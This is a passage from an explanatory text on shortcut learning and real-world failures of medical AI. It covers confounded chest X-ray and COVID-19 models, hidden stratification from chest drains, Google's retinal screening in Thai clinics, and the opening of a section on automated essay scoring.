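Hospitals could study Epic's model only from the outside, since Epic had already chosen its training data and labels. Chest X-ray researchers have more freedom because large collections of labelled images are public. They can train a model, change one thing in the training data, train it again and compare the two versions. The best evidence on shortcuts in medicine therefore comes from research models. Hospitals never used most of these models on patients, but controlled experiments with them show how a model comes to rely on a misleading cue and why its test score doesn't reveal this.

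### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

An X-ray image contains signs of which hospital produced it. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of the frame to mark left or right, and hospitals differ in their tokens, scanners and image processing. Hospitals also differ in the proportion of their patients who have pneumonia. A model trained on images from several hospitals could therefore learn to recognise the hospital and use it to predict pneumonia.

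In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana University network. Some of this gap was probably real, because most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The labelling may have widened the gap, because the software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility.

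The researchers trained a standard convolutional network on images from Mount Sinai, from NIH or from both, and measured its AUROC on images held back from training:

| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

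A network trained at either Mount Sinai or NIH did worse at the other hospital. More surprisingly, the pooled network (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the two hospitals together, but on each hospital separately it was no better than a network trained only there.

AUROC compares random pairs of a true case and a non-case, and in a pooled test the two images often come from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia in the two collections, but only 20% of those without. So in 73% of random pairs, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other image is from NIH, and a rule that uses only the hospital ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time by chance. Together these give an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran such a rule on their test images, and it scored 0.861.

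The pooled network's AUROC in Indiana was 0.815, higher than that of either other network, so pooling may have helped a little. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, which makes all the Indiana figures imprecise. The clearer problem is that the pooled network's AUROC of 0.931 at its own hospitals was a poor guide to its performance in Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases, the network correctly left 71% of non-cases unflagged at its own hospitals, but only 23% in Indiana.

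### How easily a network can identify the hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens helped, but the network could identify the source without them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of those regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

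The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards in every test image. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the portable scans from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department, so a network could use the scanner to help predict pneumonia.

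None of this proves that a network trained to find pneumonia uses the hospital to do it. Information can be present in a model's internal numbers without affecting its diagnosis (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026). To show that the network relies on the hospital, researchers need an experiment that changes how well the hospital predicts pneumonia.

### Reversing the correlation

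An invented example shows what such a change should do. Suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 X-rays, and each prints its own marker on the image. Pneumonia is present in 900 of the patients at hospital A and 100 of those at hospital B. A careful reading of the lungs gives the right answer 75% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike.

A rule that calls every image from A pneumonia and every image from B healthy is right 90% of the time. Adding the lungs doesn't improve on this. At A, the odds of pneumonia are 9 to 1 before anyone looks at the image. Healthy-looking lungs divide the odds by three (0.75/0.25), which leaves them at 3 to 1 in favour of pneumonia. At B, suspicious lungs raise the odds from 1 to 9 to only 1 to 3. The best possible use of both cues therefore gives the same answers as the marker alone. A third column of work begins when the hospitals swap patients:

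| | As in training | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia at hospital A | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Pneumonia at hospital B | 100 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Correct answers from the marker | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| Correct answers from the lungs | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) |

The rule that performed worse in testing is the only useful one after the reversal. Real networks fall between the two rules because training also rewards accurate probabilities, and evidence from the lungs still makes the probabilities more accurate.

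For one experiment, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at the two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
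| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on held-out images from the same two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. Its performance in Indiana seems to have got worse, though with 39 cases the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The results from the original two hospitals are much less uncertain. Since the sets were the same size and had the same overall rate of pneumonia, the most plausible reason for the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

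### COVID-19 detectors

The COVID-19 pandemic produced training data even more lopsided than this. In early 2020, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so developers gathered what they could and added older images of people without the disease from a different source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021, rebuilt a typical training set with 408 positive images, which volunteers had collected from scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Because an image's source perfectly predicted its label, a model could use any systematic difference between the sources, such as arrows drawn on figures, to predict the diagnosis. The researchers call this worst-case confounding.

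They also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. But the positive images came from several hospitals, while the negative images came from only one and were taken at a different time.

DeGrave and colleagues found that each model had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from its own set. On images from the other set, the AUROC fell to 0.76 for one model and 0.70 for the other. Both models, including the one trained on the Spanish set, lost roughly half or more of their advantage over chance.

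The researchers checked some of the other possible explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network didn't cause it. Concept shift might also have caused it, because images in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with clear lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

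DeGrave and colleagues tested their own reconstructions. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) similarly tested three models that other developers had published, COVIDNet, CoroNet and DarkCovidNet, and found that all three performed much worse on outside images.

It's unclear whether these failures affected patients. According to the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), several hospitals installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, but possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

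### Finding the regions a model used

A drop on outside data suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify it. DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image according to how much it contributed to the model's output. Their method gives pixel *i* of image *x* the value

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

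Here *f* is the model's output and *x′* is a reference image, drawn from the training images without COVID-19. The number α sets the mix of the patient's image and the reference image, from only the reference at 0 to only the patient's at 1. At each mix, the method measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the pixel, and multiplies that by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. It then averages these products over many mixes and many reference images.

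Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but others highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. Clinicians who reviewed 500 maps for *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* often found that the maps emphasised bones and soft tissue.

Saliency maps show where a model's evidence lies but not what it is, so a bright patch over the lungs could mean signs of infection or an unusual level of contrast. They also can't pinpoint a cue such as sharpness, which is spread over the whole image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that some shortcut signals are invisible to people. Checking only a few maps can also be falsely reassuring, and Janizek told the Allen School that the problems became clear only across many images.

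The researchers therefore added a second method, training a pair of generative networks to make negative X-rays look as if they came from the positive collection, and vice versa. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also added and removed markers and changed the borders of the image. The altered images reliably fooled the detectors. Because the networks made all these changes together, the method couldn't show which ones had fooled the detectors.

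The researchers took one X-ray from a positive patient and one from a negative patient, and swapped the left-right markers by hand. The marker from the positive image raised the model's estimate for the negative patient from about one in a million to about 50%. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for the positive patient only to about 99%, so the model was clearly using other cues too. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The test used only one pair of images, but it is direct evidence that the marker, a piece of metal or text, changed the model's estimate.

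DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut can still raise a model's score in external validation. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) about equally well in both sets. If men made up more of the COVID-19 cases at every hospital, a model could use sex to score well at a new one. The researchers conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. This estimate is rough, because AUROC doesn't divide neatly into shares, but it means that even the AUROC of 0.76 probably overstated how well the models detected disease.

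### A review that found no usable models

These weaknesses were common. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers from January to October 2020 that used X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. According to the published version, they found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and reviewed in detail the 62 that were documented well enough. They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

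The preprint counted 61 studies in the last group and reported that 47 of them had tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen claimed an external test, but one of these had used images already in its training set. Fifty-four had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Several used children as the patients without COVID-19, so a model could have scored well just by telling children from adults. The best-performing types of network for X-rays had reported accuracies between 88% and 99%.

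The verdict covers the first ten months of the pandemic, when researchers were in a hurry, and it concerns only whether the papers had enough evidence for their claims. One of the models might have been good, but its developers hadn't shown that it was.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A model can also fail in the hospital that supplied its training data. A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. X-rays taken after treatment show the tube but are still labelled "pneumothorax".

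*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. He then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUROC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, but 0.94 for the four fifths with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

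An untreated collapsed lung can kill, but a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the cases where a warning would have been useful. The overall score did not show this because most of the patients it covered had already been treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a class contains unrecognised subgroups and the model does badly on some of them.

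Shortcuts are only one reason a model can perform worse on some kinds of case than on others. A model for hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures, because those are harder to see. Testing at another hospital wouldn't reveal that a model relies on chest drains, just as it wouldn't reveal that Epic's sepsis model relies on antibiotic orders.

Developers can find such subgroups by labelling them in advance, if they know what to look for. They can also study the errors, as the radiologist did, or use software to group similar cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping by software on the collapsed-lung X-rays. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors, compared with 84% in the group with few. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same software failed to separate the subgroups usefully.

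The drain shortcut can also look like sex bias. Earlier research had found that models detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that men and women in the data had drains at different rates. Balancing the data for drains removed the significant gap between the sexes.

### Newer models, with and without the image

Larger models haven't removed the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes work that found the same dependence on chest drains in several models based on CLIP, a method that learns by matching images to text. It also cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust when the source of the images changed.

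*RoentMod* (2025) took X-rays without any disease and used a generative model to add one finding at a time. The addition also changed the predictions for other conditions in every diagnostic model tested, including foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the estimate for a hernia. Some of the effect may be reasonable, since diseases do occur together, and some may come from flaws in the artificial images, but these reasons less easily explain a change in every other prediction.

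Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. Researchers can test these models more bluntly by removing the image and counting how many questions the model still answers correctly.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the picture, and then removed the pictures. Most of the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer. That score would rank very low on an ordinary leaderboard, although refusing is the right response when the picture is missing.

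In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers asked vision-language models whether particular findings were present in chest X-rays, then repeated the questions with random noise or a cat photograph in place of each X-ray. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model adapted to medicine, still gave all the correct answers it had given with the X-rays, and Mistral-Small-4-119B gave 87% of its own. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, and for most of the cat photographs it replied that there was no chest.

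The share of correct answers a model keeps can be misleading, because a model that says "no" to every question will keep every correct "no", whatever the image shows. With the image removed, Mistral's model said "yes" only 1.6% of the time and still kept 86% of its correct answers, so most of those answers must have been "no". Its accuracy was therefore weak evidence of whether it could find disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models with good average scores fail on particular findings.

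Sometimes the fault is in the test. *MIRAGE* (2026) trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison. The result shows that a model can work out many of the answers from the wording of the questions, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays. It doesn't show that the other models ignored the images, because the small model had the advantage of practising on questions from the same source.

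### Pooling, balancing and masking

Zech and colleagues' results suggest that training on more hospitals solves the problem only if the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports that adding a large outside collection of X-rays to the training data made a model considerably worse at detecting four of nine diseases on images from the original source, possibly because the new images had different labels and came from older patients.

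DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that each hospital should contribute both positive and negative cases. Otherwise, later corrections can't do much, because if every positive image comes from one source, a method that stops the model from detecting the source will also stop it from detecting the disease. They didn't think this was enough by itself, since other cues can remain.

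Balancing the data is the remedy with the best experimental support. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUROC was almost the same at the original hospitals as in Indiana. But it was only 0.739, so although balancing made the original hospitals' score a better guide to performance elsewhere, the model still wasn't good. Researchers can balance only the cues they know about. Somebody had to notice the inverted colours at Mount Sinai, and a radiologist had to record which patients had drains.

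Masking blacks out everything except the lungs, which removes markers and arrows but not the traces of the hospital in the lungs themselves, and most regions of the NIH images contained such traces. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* cites a study in which Bassi and Attux masked the images this way and still found bias from the source database. A mask would also leave much of a chest drain visible, because the drain often lies across the lung.

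Developers can instead train a model to ignore a known cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek and Erion, 2020) describes a model trained to ignore the direction of the X-ray beam, which performed better at outside hospitals. But the cue may also carry medical information. Portable scanners, for instance, tend to be used on the sickest patients, so a model trained to ignore the type of scanner may become less accurate at predicting severity.

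More detailed labels limit the cues a model can learn to rely on. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* compared a model that learned only which diseases an image showed with one that also learned where they were. The second did significantly better on outside data. But experts have to mark each abnormality by hand, which is why the big public collections took their labels from written reports instead.

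## Google's eye-disease screening in Thai clinics

When Google's system for screening diabetic eye disease was used in Thai clinics, it declined to give an answer for more than a fifth of the photographs. The answers it did give were mostly right, unlike those of the chest X-ray models when the images came from a new hospital. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how this affected the nurses who used the system and their patients.

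### The disease and the wait for a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels swell and leak, and in the advanced "proliferative" stage, fragile new vessels grow that can bleed and destroy sight. About 30% of people with diabetes have the disease, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026). Early treatment prevents most of the blindness, but patients often notice nothing until late in the disease, so health services try to photograph the retinas of people with diabetes regularly.

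An expert grades the disease in each photograph as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Moderate disease or worse is called "referable", because the patient should see an ophthalmologist. Diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, is another reason for referral.

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those patients every year, or 13,500 per specialist. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and, as Beede and colleagues report, emailed the normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches that covered several weeks. The reply typically took another week or two. The whole wait could last up to 10 weeks, according to MIT Technology Review, whereas Google's system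 could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

Most of the nurses could see that a retina was abnormal but couldn't say how severe the disease was, and they expected to learn from the system's gradings. Several also wanted to use its results to support their readings when doctors dismissed them.

### Laboratory results on gradable photographs

Google's system is a convolutional network. It passes many small filters over the photograph, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge or a dark spot, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Training on photographs graded by experts determines which patterns the network treats as signs of disease.

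The medical journal *JAMA* published the results that made the system famous (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016). Three to seven doctors graded each of the 128,175 training photographs for disease and image quality. They considered 118,419 of the photographs, or 92%, good enough to grade.

The finished network had an AUROC of 0.991 on a test set of 9,963 images and 0.990 on another of 1,748. medwireNews reported these figures as "accuracy", which is a different measure. At a threshold chosen for high sensitivity, the network caught 97.5% of referable cases in the larger set, with a specificity of 93.4%. In the smaller set, it caught 96.1%, with a specificity of 93.9%.

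*Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), a study of a rival product, notes that clinicians had removed the poor-quality images beforehand, so the results might not carry over to a clinic. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues then tested the network on images from Thailand's screening programme. This was a proper external validation and addressed the concern that Thai patients or cameras might be different, but all 25,326 of its images were also gradable.

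Gulshan and colleagues claimed only what they had shown, and they ended their paper by calling for research on whether using the algorithm in a clinic was feasible and whether it would improve care.

### Eleven clinics

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes the fieldwork. Over eight months, Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, and her team regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the system.

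The developers had designed the system to reject any photograph below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. The doctors who graded Google's original collection had judged fewer than 8% of its images ungradable, though they used their own standard rather than the system's.

Lighting matters because the camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which shrinks in a bright room. Staff can darken the room or give the patient eye drops that widen the pupil. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* used a hand-held camera to measure the effect of dilating the pupils of 700 patients. Before dilation, 31.0% of the patients had at least one eye that a physician grader couldn't assess, compared with 11.4% afterwards, so small pupils are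 a problem for people as well as for Google's network.

When the system rejected an image, the patient was supposed to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for patients who had no car or couldn't easily get time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

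The system also needed to upload each photograph to a remote server, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she and her colleagues had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

A test on stored photographs that doctors have already judged gradable can't measure the effects of the clinics' lighting, the nurses' pace or the internet connection. The system did help when it worked. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

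### Correct results on the day

A patient gets a correct result on the day only if the system accepts the photograph and then grades it correctly:

$$P(\text{correct on the day}) = P(\text{graded})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{graded})$$

The laboratory studies estimated the second factor. An invented example shows how much the first one matters. A clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have referable disease. The network correctly grades 95% of the photographs it accepts, in both sick and healthy patients. In the right-hand column, it rejects the photographs of 20% of patients in each group, and the clinic refers all of those patients.

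| | No rejections | 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 95 | 76 |
| Sick patients missed | 5 | 4 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 855 | 684 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 45 | 36 |
| Patients without a result | 0 | 200 |
| Correct results on the day | 950 (95%) | 760 (76%) |
| Patients sent to a specialist | 140 | 312 |

In both columns, the network is 95% accurate on the photographs it grades, so a laboratory test would not distinguish them. But in the clinic, the number of referrals more than doubles, and specialists would see only one more sick patient (96, of whom 76 were flagged and 20 had their photographs rejected, compared with 95).

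The example gives a rate per patient, while the figure from Thailand is per image, and each patient has two eyes. If the system rejects 20% of images and the failures are independent, 36% of patients will have at least one eye without a result. In practice the failures aren't independent, since small pupils usually affect both eyes, so the real share is between 20% and 36%.

### The cost of declining to answer

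Declining to grade poor images is an important safeguard in screening because it avoids wrong answers, and a falsely reassured patient may not come back for a year or more. The left-hand column of the table overstates how well a system without this safeguard would perform, because it assumes that the network reads poor photographs as well as good ones.

If the model were instead right about only 70% of the 200 poor photographs, it would flag 14 of the 20 sick patients in that group and miss six. It would also flag 54 of the 180 healthy patients, so 68 people would have to travel. Rejecting all 200 photographs would make everyone in the group travel, adding 132 journeys to avoid six missed cases.

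That still looks like a reasonable trade if referred patients go for an examination. If everyone with a positive result goes, more than 70% of the patients with rejected photographs must also go for rejection to find more of the sick than grading does. Fewer may go, because a nurse has told them only that the photograph was unclear. In a randomised trial described in Retinal Physician, 22% of young people with diabetes completed an eye examination after an ordinary referral, compared with 100% of those who got an AI screening on the spot. Thai adults may behave differently.

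A clinic cannot safely assume that people with ungradable photographs are healthy and send them home. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable photographs again. Among those who got a result, about one in seven had the disease.

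*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of American Indian and Alaska Native patients, includes 799 people who had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable photograph. Doctors had diagnosed proliferative disease in 2.6% of them and macular oedema in 2.9%. The study concludes that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common in this group than in other patients, but the figures exclude people who never went for the examination.

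Instead of relying on automatic referral, Beede's team changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. This uses some of the specialists' scarce time, but it spares patients the journey when a specialist can read the rejected image. MIT Technology Review mentions two other ideas: training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

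### Identical models and an unfamiliar camera

A quality check protects patients only from photographs that the system rates as poor. A sharp photograph from an unfamiliar camera may pass the check and still get the wrong grade. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reports that Thailand's programme used at least seven camera models, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

D'Amour and colleagues investigated this kind of risk in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained several networks to detect diabetic retinopathy using the same data, design and procedure, so the networks differed only in random choices made during training, such as some of the starting values. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The researchers then tested the networks on ordinary held-out images and on images from a fifth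 type of camera that was absent from the training data.

The AUROC varied more between the networks on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test set. The calibration of two of the networks was also compared, and it was nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but markedly different on the fifth. On that camera, a score that meant a 30% risk from one network could therefore mean a different risk from the other, and a buyer could not have learned this from the ordinary test.

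The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and test score don't determine which of many possible models a developer ends up with. The star-and-moon network in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment could also have learned several rules, but its training favoured the simplest, whereas the differences among D'Amour and colleagues' networks came from chance. A developer who retrains a network on the same data and gets the same score therefore can't assume that the new version will behave like the old one in a clinic with a different camera, so someone has to test each version on images from the cameras it will be used with.

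These were laboratory experiments, and there is no evidence that underspecification caused the trouble in Thailand. Cameras remain a practical concern, though. In *From Canon to Nikon*, Tang (2026) studied photographs of 8,524 patients in Brazil and found that those taken with a Nikon were more than twice as likely to be of inadequate quality as those taken with a Canon. The Canon costs more than twice as much, even refurbished, so clinics with less money may end up with more unusable images. Tang also tested a retinal foundation model on 12 diagnostic tasks. The gap in its performance between the two cameras varied widely by task, and neither sharper images nor a different classifier reliably closed it.

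### Accuracy and rejection in later use

Three later publications report how Google's system performed in the field. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, evaluated it at nine primary care sites in Thailand. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites of the Aravind Eye Hospital. Drinkwater, Li and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested it in a remote part of Western Australia.

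| | Thailand | India | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2018–2020 | 2019–2023 | 2024 |
| Patients analysed | 7,651 | 4,537 | 94 |
| Ungradable | 8–39% of images | 13% of patients | 2% of images |
| Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Specificity for sight-threatening disease | 95.4% | 96.4% | 97.5% |

The Thai ungradable rate comes from Retinal Physician's summary of the trial, and the Indian one is calculated from Brant and colleagues' count of 3,941 patients with gradable photographs. The sensitivities aren't strictly comparable because the Indian and Australian figures are for severe or proliferative disease. The Australian figure is also based on only 13 images.

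The Thai trial is good evidence that the network was never the main problem. Retina specialists, who checked every image as a safety measure, caught 84.8% of the sight-threatening cases, significantly fewer than the network, with almost the same specificity. But the trial can't show that Google had fixed the problems Beede and colleagues found. It ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and seems to be the study they worked alongside, so the high accuracy and the rejected photographs date from the same period. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy.

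The strongest evidence about the system in routine use comes from India, where it had screened 600,000 patients. About half of its flags for severe or proliferative disease were correct, roughly what the formula for positive predictive value gives when 3.7% of patients have the condition. It graded about four of the 146 patients with such disease too mildly, but still as moderate, so they got a referral anyway. Brant and colleagues therefore report that it missed nobody who needed a referral, though with 146 cases, a true miss rate of up to about 2% would be compatible with that result.

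These accuracy figures again exclude the 596 patients without a gradable photograph. If the system gave none of them an answer, about 84% of all patients in the sample got a correct answer about severe disease. That is better than the 76% in the invented clinic, but well below the 96% expected from the accuracy on gradable images. Rejection was rarer than in the early Thai clinics. However, the Indian figure counts patients and comes from a specialist eye hospital's network, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to Google.

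Other companies' products vary widely in performance. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In an English comparison of eight systems, all caught at least 95.8% of proliferative cases, but the share of screening visits they flagged ranged from 23% to 74%. English clinics send flagged images to human graders, so a poor choice of system there wastes staff time more than it makes patients travel unnecessarily.

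Some programmes now try to improve the photographs instead of the network. In *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) evaluate a Stanford programme's measures to raise the share of images its AI could grade. In a Temple University study, primary care staff took many unusable images, and one of the researchers later suggested to The Hospitalist that robotic cameras might remove some of the operators' errors.

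The Australian clinics used an automated camera and dilated patients' pupils when necessary, and Google's system rejected only four of 188 photographs. A competitor, SELENA+, rejected 24 of the same photographs, 13 of which ophthalmologists could read, so the rejection rate depends on the system's design as well as on the clinic. Fewer rejections aren't necessarily better, because Google's system graded 10 of the 14 photographs that the ophthalmologists found ungradable, and nobody can say whether those grades were right.

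Google's system detected all 39 images with referable disease in that study. But no software was available to connect it to the clinics' viewing platform, so Drinkwater and colleagues ran it on the photographs later, in batches, and no patient got a result from it the same day.

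## Automated marking of school essays

American states use automated engines to mark essays on standardised tests, and the engines pass some essays to people. These tests can affect whether a teenager graduates and how the state rates a school. An engine can match human markers closely on average and still give a few students badly wrong scores. Whether anyone notices these errors depends largely on which essays a person reads.

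### How an engine learns to mark

An essay-scoring engine predicts the score a human marker would give. The earliest, Project Essay Grade (1966), used linear regression, a weighted sum of surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*). Later engines added many more features of grammar and vocabulary. One is e-rater, owned by ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams. Newer research models use neural networks, which learn their own features from the text.

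All of these engines need essays that people have already marked. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the state prepares its engine for STAAR, the Texas school test. Students first answer new questions in a trial that doesn't affect their results. Educators pick sample answers that clearly illustrate each score, and human scorers use these to learn the marking scheme. The agency then trains the engine on answers and human scores from the trial, and tests it for each question on answers it hasn't processed. The engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and its scores must have a similar distribution to theirs.

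A scoring engine trained on one set of questions may not work on another. New Hampshire went back to human marking in 2024 because its contractor, Cambium, had not yet trained the engine to score the state's new writing questions (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). This avoided a foreseeable distribution shift.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers most often report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK:

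$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the number of essays that got score *i* from the human and score *j* from the machine. E is the number expected if both markers kept their overall mix of scores but handed them out at random. It equals the number of essays the human scored *i* times the number the machine scored *j*, divided by the total number of essays. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Because the difference between the two scores is squared, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

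Suppose a human and a machine each mark 100 essays from 0 to 2:

| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Human: 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Human: 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

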